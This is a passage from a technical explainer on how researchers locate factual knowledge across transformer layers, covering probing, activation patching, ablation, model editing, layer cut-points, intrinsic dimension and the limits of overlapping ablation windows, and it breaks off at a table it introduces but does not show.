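# Locating stored knowledge in a transformer by layer range: low, middle and high layers, overlapping windows, and what follows for editing and compression

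## What it means for a layer range to hold information

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The text passes through a stack of similar layers, 32 in a small modern model and more than a hundred in some large ones. Researchers often report that one part of the stack holds a certain kind of information, such as recurring phrases in the low layers or facts about famous people in the middle ones. A layer range is a set of consecutive layers that a researcher treats as one unit.

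The claim that "layers 5 to 10 hold this fact" can mean at least five different things, and each meaning can point to different layers of the same model. Following a single prompt from the first layer to the last helps show why.

### One prompt through 32 layers

The example here is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", given to a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released openly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists these as 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text the model handles, either a word or a fragment of one. A real tokenizer might well split "Eiffel" into fragments, but this example treats each of the five words as one token.

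A lookup table first gives each token a vector, called its embedding. The embedding of "Tower" is the same in every text, whether the tower is in Paris or Pisa. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each of the five positions. The running total at a position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

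Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: each of its heads compares a position with itself and the earlier ones, and copies over a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. At "Tower", a head can fetch something from "Eiffel", after which the vector can stand for one particular landmark. The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) then transforms each position separately. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at position $i$, then

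$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where the attention output $a$ depends on all positions up to $i$, and the MLP output $m$ depends only on $x + a$ at position $i$ itself. After layer 31, the prediction comes from the vector at the last position, "in". The unembedding matrix converts that vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A model that has learned the fact gives "Paris" a high probability.

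Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "Tower" cannot depend on later words such as "is in", which indicate whether the question concerns the tower's city, height or architect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that depth also limits attention, because a head in layer 3 can only draw on other positions as they stand at layer 3. If the "Tower" position acquires "Paris" in layer 10, no head can retrieve it from there before layer 11.

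For claims about location, though, the plus signs in the formula matter most, because they mean that a layer adds to the stream and leaves what was there in place. Beckmann and Queloz describe this as adding without erasing, which is a little too strong, since a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. But whatever layer 6 writes is usually still there at layer 25, even if layer 25 did nothing to produce it.

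### Facts and the key-value memory hypothesis

Most of this research defines a fact narrowly, as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (Paris, is located in, France), and the running prompt corresponds to (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the researcher checks whether the model completes it with the object. This definition leaves out most of what people would call knowledge, but it lets an experimenter change the subject and keep the relation, or reword the relation ("is situated in") and keep the subject, and see which change affects the result.

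The idea behind much of the search for facts is that MLP sublayers work as key-value memories. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the standard formula for the sublayer (leaving out bias terms):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the second is its value. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the incoming vector matches the key, the function $f$ suppresses weak matches, and the sublayer adds up the values, weighted by the resulting coefficients. In the simplest version of this account, one key matches the Eiffel Tower and its value points toward "Paris". Llama models add a third matrix that scales the coefficients, but the key-value interpretation still applies. The 8B model has 14,336 such pairs per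 layer, or 458,752 in total. MLP sublayers also contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for stored knowledge.

To test the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 (the paper counts from 1), the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while layers 10 to 16 had more patterns of meaning, such as passages about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed the passage that most activated its key at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

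This is decent evidence that MLP sublayers detect patterns and change the prediction in response, but much weaker evidence that any one slot contains a fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's slots, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual slot in it. Beckmann and Queloz explain recall with a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron wired to an "in San Francisco" neuron, but they call this an idealized case because real models spread such features over many neurons.

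The hypothesis is still widely used. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a site of factual storage. But Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading" in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a rival account in which the vector for the subject already contains all its attributes added together, and the MLP only selects the one that matches the relation. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, froze the MLP, and set the subject vectors to encode new facts. The frozen MLP retrieved many of the new facts, which a lookup table of the old ones could not have done. Their evidence from full-size models is only correlational.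 The two accounts may also conflict less in full-size models than in one-layer ones, because a full-size model has to assemble the vector for a name like "Eiffel Tower" from several tokens. Early MLP sublayers could do this by lookup, and later ones could select the attribute.

### Five questions inside "where is it stored?"

An invented 32-layer model shows how far apart the possible answers can be. Only a few of its layers affect which city it names for the Eiffel Tower. Layers 0 to 2 combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a landmark vector at the "Tower" position. The MLP sublayer in layer 6 responds to that vector by adding one unit of a "Paris" direction. The MLP sublayer in layer 11 is a backup that adds the same unit only if it is missing from the residual stream. An attention head in layer 18 copies the city directions from "Tower" to "in", where the strongest one becomes the model's answer.

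| Question | Test | Result in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| From which layers can someone read the information? | Train a probe (a small classifier) on other landmarks, then use it to predict the city from the vector at "Tower" | Layers 6 to 31 |
| Which activations carry it to the answer? | Copy one vector into a run on "The Leaning Tower is in" and see whether Pisa becomes Paris | "Tower" after layers 2 to 17; "in" after layers 18 to 31 |
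| Which layers does the answer depend on? | Delete one layer at a time | Layers 0, 1, 2 and 18 |
| Which weights acquired it in training? | Compare the weights before and after the model learned this fact | MLP sublayers of layers 6 and 11 |
| At which layers can someone change it? | Alter one MLP sublayer so that it adds three units of "Rome" when it meets the landmark vector | Layers 3 to 17 |

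No layer appears in all five rows. The probe works at layer 25 only because the residual stream still carries what layer 6 wrote. Copying the "Tower" vector after layer 3 works even though the vector does not contain "Paris" yet, because it identifies the landmark and layer 6 can still look up the city. Deleting layer 6 has no effect because layer 11 compensates. An edit at layer 14 can overwrite the fact even though that layer plays no part in storing or retrieving it.

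Real models show the same kinds of disagreement. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. They read intermediate vectors with lenses, which convert a vector into the words it most favors. "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" and again at the final token. When they swapped the state at the city token for another, the model named the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the final token worked in at most 8%, so the model was not using the readable state name there to work out the capital.

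The copying experiment also showed where the answer switched from depending on the city token to depending on the final token. Replacing the whole vector at the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, and replacing the one at the final token changed it only from layer 25 on. The layer from which the state could be read at the city token depended on the lens, and was typically layer 7 for one and layer 22 for the other. These results come from one model and 25 questions that it answered correctly, so the exact layers may not carry over.

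A larger gap appears in Llama 3.1 8B. Hochman and colleagues froze the vectors at the subject's position after a given layer and found that the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to read attributes from the subject's last token in the same model. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes worked best at about 75% of the depth, or around layer 24. The studies used different facts, but the gap more likely arises because their methods measure different things. Freezing tests whether the rest of the network, including later layers at other positions, can still produce the answer. A linear probe has to extract the answer in one step, and the stream may keep getting easier to read long after it contains enough information for the network to answer.

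Hochman and colleagues also searched for minimal sets of layers that had to process the subject for the model to keep its answer. Most sets contained several layers, and a third skipped at least one layer in between. For 80.1% of the facts, a second set also sufficed, usually a longer and deeper one. Layer 11 serves as the second set in the invented model. It is unclear whether real models use the deeper sets in ordinary operation or only after an experimenter has disrupted the usual computation.

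To find which weights acquired a fact, a researcher needs a copy of the model from before it learned the fact and one from after. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) transplants fine-tuned weights into the original model at chosen token positions. Using the new weights at only the entity tokens, or only the final token, could be enough for the model to recall a new fact about how entities relate. When the new weights were used everywhere except the entity and final tokens, the right answer was almost never among the model's top five predictions.

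Editing can change a fact at many more layers. Hase and colleagues used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by altering one MLP matrix, on the 28-layer model GPT-J. At every layer they tested except the last, the edit achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimal edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the target behavior. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behavior.

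### Why anyone wants a location

People try to locate stored knowledge for several reasons, and the question that matters most depends on the reason. Someone who wants to understand how a model produces an answer mostly needs to know what carries the information and what the answer depends on. A common tool for this is causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores selected activations to find which ones bring the answer back.

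Someone who wants to correct a wrong or outdated fact needs a layer where an edit works without altering other facts. It may not matter to them whether that layer stored the fact in the first place.

Erasing private or dangerous information requires more than changing the model's answer. The edit that added three units of "Rome" to the invented model made it answer "Rome", but the unit of "Paris" is still in the stream at "Tower", where a probe would detect it.

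Compression by layer pruning deletes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster, so it requires knowing which layers the model can do without. Testing layers one at a time can mislead. In the invented model, deleting either layer 6 or layer 11 alone does no harm, but deleting both stops the model from producing "Paris".

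## Where to draw the lines between low, middle and high layers

Researchers usually describe a fact's location as the low, middle or high layers. A transformer's design doesn't set cut-points, the layers where one range ends and the next begins, so researchers have to choose them, and their choice can change the conclusion.

### Thirds, bands and buckets

The simplest choice is equal thirds, but a third of a 32-layer model is 10⅔ layers, so the boundaries have to be rounded. Suppose an experimenter deletes one layer at a time and records how far the probability of "Paris" falls. The probability drops by 2 percentage points for layer 9, 5 for layer 10, 2 for layer 11, 1 for layer 12 and zero for every other layer.

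| Low range | Middle range | Share of the loss in low layers | Share in middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 11 to 21 | 70% | 30% |
| 0 to 9 | 10 to 20 | 20% | 80% |

Both rows are reasonable ways to round, but the fact is low-layer under one and middle-layer under the other. A peak at layer 11 would also change from middle to low if the low range grew from 0–10 to 0–11. Overlapping ranges would put the peak in both, which avoids the sudden change of label but doesn't settle whether the fact is low-layer or middle-layer.

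Numbering conventions can also move a cut by one layer without anyone noticing. If numbering starts at 0, layer 10 is the same layer as layer 11 in a paper where numbering starts at 1. Its output is also at entry 11 in software that stores the embedding as entry 0.

Some researchers instead use unequal bands based on a pattern in the model. *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) describes ELC-BERT, a 12-layer model in which each layer learns how much weight to give the output of every earlier one. The learned weights suggested one band for layers 1 to 5, which rely on the embedding, another for layers 6 to 10, which give little weight to the lowest layers, and separate bands for layers 11 and 12, which each have their own pattern. Bands like these may fit the model better than thirds, but a fair comparison has to divide each band's total by its number of layers. Otherwise, even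 if every layer contributed equally, a five-layer band would have five times the total of a single layer.

A researcher with a practical goal can also try a few divisions and keep whichever works best. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, did this for a decoding method, meaning a way of choosing the next word from a model's predictions. DoLa applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer as well as to the last one, and favors words that gained probability in between. In their illustration, a question about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally likely throughout the stack while "Olympia" climbs, so the comparison favors "Olympia". The score of a word $x$ is

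$$\log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x)$$

where $q_N$ is the final prediction and $q_M$ is the prediction from layer $M$. At each step the method picks as $M$ the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It searches only within one bucket of layers, which the researchers chose for each task using validation data. The table gives the buckets for the four LLaMA models, with the embedding as number 0.

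| Model | Buckets | Chosen for TruthfulQA | Chosen for FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 32 layers | 0–15, 16–31 | 16–31 | 0–15 |
| 13B, 40 layers | 0–19, 20–39 | 20–39 | 0–19 |
| 33B, 60 layers | 0–19, 20–39, 40–59 | 40–59 | 0–19 |
| 65B, 80 layers | 0–19, 20–39, 40–59, 60–79 | 60–79 | 0–19 |

DoLa's buckets are meant to limit tuning to between two and four runs per task, and they do that well, but they are less useful as a map of the model. In models with 40 or more layers, every bucket is 20 layers wide, so the lowest one covers half of the 13B model and a quarter of the 65B model. Hugging Face's widely used code library lets users choose "low" or "high" layers for DoLa. For models with more than 40 layers, these options select the first 20 and the last 20, so neither includes the middle 40 layers of an 80-layer model.

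The winning bucket also doesn't show where the model stores its facts. TruthfulQA and FACTOR both test factual accuracy, but the top bucket won on TruthfulQA and the bottom bucket won on FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers. TruthfulQA has short answers in which most words matter to the fact, while FACTOR has long sentences with many words that need no correction. The bucket contains only the layers that DoLa compares with the last one, and by the method's logic, the useful knowledge enters after those layers.

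One advantage of buckets is that the best bucket can vary less between data samples than the best single layer. When Chuang and colleagues fixed $M$ for LLaMA-7B and tested it on two random samples of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the best choice was layer 10 on one sample and layer 2 on the other. Both layers are in the lower bucket.

### Does the stack have natural boundaries?

Cut-points would be less arbitrary if the model's own behavior changed at particular depths. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that it does, in four stages:

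1. In detokenization, the model combines neighboring tokens into words and names, as with "Eiffel" and "Tower".
2. In feature engineering, it builds up information about what the text means.
3. In prediction ensembling, many components together turn that information into candidates for the next token.
4. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove what is no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

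The proposal started from experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two openly available model families. In separate experiments, the researchers deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers. The altered models kept between 72% and 95% of their original accuracy, except after some changes to the first and last layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia, but did much less damage in GPT-2.

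These tests identify the ends of the stack but give little guidance on where to divide the layers between them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a deletion experiment that found even less structure. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text.

The inner borders of the four stages therefore rest on other measurements. Lad and colleagues read off a prediction after every layer and found that it moved little toward the final prediction in the first half of the layers. They also counted prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons that strongly raise the probability of certain tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower it. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint, peaked at about 85% of the depth and became less common from about 90%, while suppression neurons were most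 common in the final layers. In a 32-layer model, these results put one border near layer 16 and another around layers 27 to 29.

None of these borders is sharp. Lad and colleagues call them "fuzzy" and say that stages can overlap. Their curves are averages over many tokens, and different tokens may switch at different depths. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B's predictions for words like "was" and "the" had stopped changing by the middle layers, but its predictions for a name and a date were still changing near the top. Averaging over many such tokens would produce a gentle slope even if the prediction for each token changed abruptly.

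The end of detokenization may be the clearest border, at least in some models. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching (copying activations between runs) to trace the process to layer 1 in Llama 2 7B. Across twelve models, though, the depth depended on how the model represents word order. Detokenization took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which works inside the attention calculation, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

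Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for boundaries in the geometry of the vectors instead. They studied five models with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer. This is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the vectors vary. For example, points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of one, even in a space with thousands of coordinates.

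The estimate comes from distances between neighbors. In a region of dimension $d$ with evenly spread points, the number of neighbors within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor, then

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

A ratio of 2 implies one dimension, and a ratio of about 1.07 implies ten. The researchers applied a statistical version of this calculation to the last token of 20-token passages, using 50,000 passages from each of three text collections.

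The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096, and it rose and fell with depth. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, a high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT 6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the end. The main phase seems to reflect real language processing, since the dimension stayed low in all layers when the researchers shuffled the words, and the peak grew during training. Probes for grammar and meaning also reached about their best accuracy in this phase.

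Cheng and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, but the exact edges depend on a convention. They end the phase at the first inflection point after the maximum, roughly where the curve is falling fastest, and start it where the rising curve reaches the same height. This is better than choosing edges by eye because other people can apply the same rule, but a different rule, such as half the maximum height, could move an edge by a layer or more.

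The two accounts agree only loosely on depth. In Pythia 6.9B, which both cover, Lad and colleagues put a major change near layer 16, which falls inside the other account's high-dimensional phase rather than at either edge. A result at layer 18 would therefore belong to the middle phase on one account and to the prediction-making half on the other. The accounts need not contradict each other, because the variety of the vectors and their closeness to a final prediction can change at different depths. They do agree about layer 10, which equal thirds could not classify. It falls well inside both feature engineering and the high-dimensional phase, at least in the four models where that phase starts early.

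A newer result makes high intrinsic dimension a less reliable marker of the middle layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers of models including Llama 3.1 8B. Cheng and colleagues had found a rise in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different estimators and very different text. Cheng and colleagues used unrelated passages, while Zhang and colleagues used successive steps of the models' answers to 50 math problems. My best guess is that the text explains the conflicting results, but nobody has run the comparison that would separate its effect from the estimator's. Until someone does, a boundary based on intrinsic dimension should come with a description of the text used to measure it.

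### Comparing models by relative depth

Layer 20 is near the top of a 24-layer model but a quarter of the way up an 80-layer one, so researchers often compare models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) provided early support for this approach in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They studied BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. They trained probes for tasks such as labeling parts of speech and working out which phrases refer to the same thing. The most useful layers for a given task were at roughly the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions.

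That comparison is between two models of the same family with similar training, and later work often extends it much further. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) explicitly assume that a layer at 75% of the depth of a 32-layer model (layer 24) plays a role analogous to one at 75% of an 80-layer model (layer 60). They needed such a rule to transfer activations between models of different sizes. But they also expected the best depth to vary with the receiving model, so they tested four depths in each model, or 16 combinations per pair of models. Relative depth is more defensible as a way to choose where to start searching than as a claim that two layers do the same job.

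The rule fails for OPT, whose high-dimensional phase starts at about 53% of the depth, against about 20% in the other four models that Cheng and colleagues studied. All five models have 32 layers, so dividing by the number of layers does not remove the difference. OPT is the only one of the five without rotary position encoding. Given what Busigin and Pinter found about such models, slower detokenization may account for part of the delay, although a difference of about ten layers seems too large for that alone.

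Cheng and colleagues found that next-token prediction tends to be better when the phase starts earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the phase and prediction error). If that holds up, the position of the phase partly reflects how good a model is, and matching models by relative depth would hide this. The evidence is limited because the 15 data points come from only five models.

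The results from Zhang and colleagues are a harder test because they include three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's model family. The researchers recorded how strongly each attention head responded while a model worked through ten math problems. They then scored pairs of heads on two kinds of information about the pair's next step. Composition is information that only the two heads together provide, and preservation is information that each provides separately. They used these scores to find which layers contained the most composition-oriented heads.

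| Model | Where composition-oriented heads concentrate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broader stretch of early to middle layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intermediate layers, alternating with preservation-oriented heads |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad, noisy interior region |

Depth does not explain the differences within Qwen3 very well, though Zhang and colleagues largely attribute them to it. They suggest that a smaller model with fewer layers has to start earlier and a deeper one can spread the work over more layers. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, so a given layer has the same relative depth in each, and something other than depth must explain why the region moved between them. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, only 11% more.

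If the two kinds of head alternate from layer to layer in Llama, no rescaling will turn them into one solid block. The boundaries also depend on which components are scored. In Qwen3-8B, scores based on the MLP sublayers alone changed gradually with depth, while adding attention produced a clearer region in the middle to later layers.

Zhang and colleagues still count all five models as showing the same pattern, because composition in each is concentrated away from the first and last layers. That reading is fair, but it locates composition only loosely, since a region in a 36-layer model could move by ten layers and still count as interior. Someone planning an intervention on Qwen3-14B could not choose a layer from the 8B result without new measurements.

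### Centre of gravity: a summary without cut-points

One way to avoid cut-points is to report an average layer. If $e_\ell$ is the effect measured at layer $\ell$, the centre of gravity is

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

For the losses at layers 9 to 12 in the example above, this gives $(9 \times 2 + 10 \times 5 + 11 \times 2 + 12 \times 1)/10 = 10.2$, wherever we draw the line between low and middle layers.

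Tenney and colleagues computed this kind of average in two ways. First, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and used the learned weights as $e_\ell$. Second, they gave each probe in a series access to one more layer than the last and credited each layer with the improvement it brought. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the second version, known as the expected layer, as an average of layer numbers weighted by each layer's share of the improvement.

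The two versions gave broadly the same order of tasks, with parts of speech early and coreference late, but placed them in different layers. In the 24-layer BERT, the improvements for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that many easy cases can be resolved early from shallow cues, even though the most useful representation forms later. So a centre of gravity means little unless it is reported with the effect that was measured.

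The learned weights can also mislead because they depend partly on the size of each layer's vectors, as *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) demonstrated with XLNet, another transformer. XLNet's embedding vectors are much smaller than the vectors in later layers, so a probe that mixes layers can give the embedding a large weight just to compensate. This lowers the centre of gravity even if the embedding contains little of the relevant information.

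Background noise can also shift the centre of gravity. If each of the 32 layers in the example showed an additional loss of half a percentage point, the centre of gravity would move from 10.2 to about 13.5, because a uniform loss pulls it toward the middle of the stack. Subtracting a baseline before calculating the centre of gravity would prevent this.

Negative effects can cause worse problems for the centre of gravity. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop when they added the last layer or two, and if such drops are large enough, the formula gives a meaningless result. For example, an effect of 3 at layer 10 and −2 at layer 30 puts the centre of gravity at layer −30.

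Even when the measured effects are positive and free of noise, the centre of gravity can fall on a layer that has no effect. Suppose that deleting either layer 4 or layer 26 causes a loss of 5 percentage points on a fact, and deleting any other layer causes no loss. The centre of gravity is $(4 \times 5 + 26 \times 5)/10 = 15$. A reader would conclude that the fact depends on the middle of the model, even though deleting layer 15 does no harm.

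Some profiles have two peaks. In OLMo, the late peak in intrinsic dimension was as high as the main one, so an average would describe neither well. A plot of the whole profile shows both peaks. Where there is room only for numbers, a large standard deviation around the centre of gravity is a warning that the average may describe the profile poorly. The standard deviation is 11 layers for the fact with two peaks and less than one for the losses at layers 9 to 12.

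## How far overlapping ranges can narrow down a location

A badly placed cut-point can hide a fact altogether. Suppose that the MLP sublayers of layers 15 and 16 each add "Paris" to the vector at "Tower", that either copy is enough for the right answer, and that no other MLP sublayer affects the answer. A researcher looks for the fact by ablation, which means removing or neutralizing part of the model and measuring what the model loses. Ablating the MLP sublayers in layers 0 to 15 doesn't change the answer, and neither does ablating those in layers 16 to 31, because one copy always survives. The fact therefore seems to be nowhere in the model. But ablating the MLP sublayers in layers 8 to 23 removes both copies, and the model no longer gives the right answer.

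Overlapping ranges can therefore reveal losses that back-to-back ranges miss, as long as the copies are close together. If each range contains $w$ layers and a new range starts every $s$ layers (the stride), any two layers up to $w - s$ apart share at least one range. Ranges of 16 layers with a stride of 8 cover every pair up to eight layers apart, but no range includes both layers 7 and 16, which are nine apart. A range would need at least 23 layers to include copies in layers 4 and 26, and losing an answer after removing that many layers from a 32-layer model is poor evidence of where the answer was stored.

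### Three ranges and four unknowns

Researchers also use overlap to narrow down a location, but it works less well for that. Suppose that in a different 32-layer model, ablating layers 0–15 lowers a score by 30 points, ablating layers 8–23 lowers it by 50, and ablating layers 16–31 lowers it by 40. Ablating all 32 layers lowers it by 70. The middle range has the largest effect, so most of the fact appears to be stored in the middle.

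To get any further, a researcher has to assume something about how effects combine. The simplest assumption is the additive model, in which the effect of a range is the sum of the effects of its parts. The edges of the three ranges cut the stack into four cells of eight layers: A (0–7), B (8–15), C (16–23) and D (24–31). The additive model then gives

$$A+B=30,\qquad B+C=50,\qquad C+D=40$$

Three equations can't determine four unknowns. Choosing a value for $B$ sets the other three, since $A = 30 - B$, $C = 50 - B$ and $D = B - 10$. If no cell has a negative effect, $B$ can be anything from 10 to 30.

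| Choice of B | A (0–7) | B (8–15) | C (16–23) | D (24–31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

A quantity is identifiable if error-free measurements allow only one value for it. Here the sum $B + C$ is identifiable, but none of the four individual cells is. The strongest cell is C in the top row and B in the bottom row, so the data don't determine which half of the model contains it. Running more prompts would not help, because the table already assumes perfect measurements.

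The whole-stack figure doesn't help to choose between the rows either, because every row adds up to 70, as the results for 0–15 and 16–31 already imply. It does test the additive model, though. Suppose that ablating A has an effect of 30 and ablating D has an effect of 40, while B and C hold copies of the same information, so that ablating only one of them has no effect but ablating both has an effect of 50. The three range effects would be the same, but ablating the whole stack would have an effect of 120 instead of 70.

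That test only works if the score can fall by 120. If the points are percentage points of probability and "Paris" started at 70%, ablating everything lowers the score by about 70 points under either account. Even if the size of the drop had no limit, the drop from ablating the whole stack would only show whether the two halves of the model interact overall. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and an interaction between A and B would not show up.

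If the additive model holds, one more measurement is enough to determine the values of all four cells. For example, if ablating layers 0–7 alone lowers the score by 12 points, the cells are 12, 18, 32 and 8. Ablating layers 0–23 would also work, as would any other range made up of an odd number of whole cells. Layers 4–19 would not work, because that range cuts A and C in half, which adds new unknowns.

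But this is an indirect way to measure the cells. Suppose each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. Calculating D takes all four results, which gives it an error of two points. Ablating the four cells directly also takes four measurements, but the error for each cell is only one point. So if effects add up, there is little reason to use overlapping ranges. The argument for using them depends on effects that don't add up, like those of the two copies of "Paris", and the equations above don't apply to those.

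### Windows that move one layer at a time

Researchers often move a window of fixed width $w$ up the stack one layer at a time. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) did this in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, where they used activation patching to study how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. Their windows were two or four layers wide and started at every layer from 0 to $L - w$ in a model with $L$ layers. They plotted each window at its midpoint.

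This gives $L - w + 1$ measurements, while the additive model has $L$ unknowns, one per layer. For 32 layers and a width of 5, there are 28 measurements, which is four too few. To see exactly what is missing, let $W_t$ be the effect of the window that starts at layer $t$, and $e_\ell$ the effect of layer $\ell$. Neighbouring windows differ by one layer at each end, so

$$W_{t+1} - W_t = e_{t+w} - e_t$$

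The windows therefore fix the difference between any two layers that are $w$ apart. With a width of 5, layers 0, 5, 10 and so on form a chain whose differences are all known, and so do layers 1, 6, 11 and so on. The values in each of the five chains can shift up or down together as long as the five shifts add up to zero, which leaves $w - 1 = 4$ undetermined directions. For example, adding one point to every layer in the first chain and subtracting one from every layer in the next would leave all 28 results unchanged.

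Adding the $w - 1$ shorter ranges that start at layer 0 removes the ambiguity. For a width of 5, these are layer 0 alone, 0–1, 0–2 and 0–3. The first gives the effect of layer 0 directly, and subtracting each range's effect from that of the next, up to the first full window, gives layers 1 to 4. The formula above gives the rest. This takes 32 measurements, as many as ablating each layer on its own, but errors build up along each chain. If each measurement had an independent error of one point, the estimate for layer 31 would be off by about 3.7 points.

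The same counting works for larger strides if $s$ divides both $w$ and $L$. The unknowns are then cells of $s$ layers, and $w/s - 1$ directions are undetermined. The three-range example has one undetermined direction, since $16/8 - 1 = 1$.

A window with no effect can be more useful than one with a large effect. If no layer has a negative effect, every layer in that window has an effect of zero. The window contains one layer from each chain, so these zeros determine the effects of the other layers in every chain. But negative effects do occur in real models, so a window could also have no effect because positive and negative effects cancel out.

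Windows also blur the profile. Suppose that layers 10 and 14 each have an effect of 10 points and no other layer has any. With windows of width 5, the profile is 10 at centres 8 to 11, 20 at centre 12, and 10 again at centres 13 to 16. The peak is at layer 12, which contributes nothing. A researcher who counts only effects above 15 points would report layer 12 and miss layers 10 and 14.

Searchlight analysis in brain imaging has the same problem. Researchers move a small region through a brain scan and test how much information it contains at each position. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* describes two kinds of distortion. A single highly informative point makes every region that includes it appear informative, so the informative area looks much too large. Two weakly informative points can each go undetected on their own,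 while regions that contain both test as informative.

In this case, a researcher can still recover both layers from the blurred profile. Windows near the bottom of the stack have no effect, so the first rise shows where layer 10 enters the window and the second shows where layer 14 does. Reading the location from the peak would be a mistake. With real data, though, noise can easily hide these rises.

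Overlapping windows can hide some patterns completely. If every second layer has an effect of 10 points and the others have none, every window of two layers has an effect of 10, and the profile is flat. Real models may come close to this. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that two kinds of attention head alternate from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the sort of pattern that a two-layer window would smooth away.

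### Redundancy and cooperation

Two layers are redundant if either can do a job without the other, and they cooperate if the job needs both. Each relationship breaks the additive model. If $c(S)$ is the effect of intervening on a set of layers $S$, the interaction between layers $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

The sign of the interaction depends on both the experiment and the layers. Ablation breaks part of a working model, while restoration, as in causal tracing, repairs part of a corrupted run. The table shows both experiments for a job worth 10 points.

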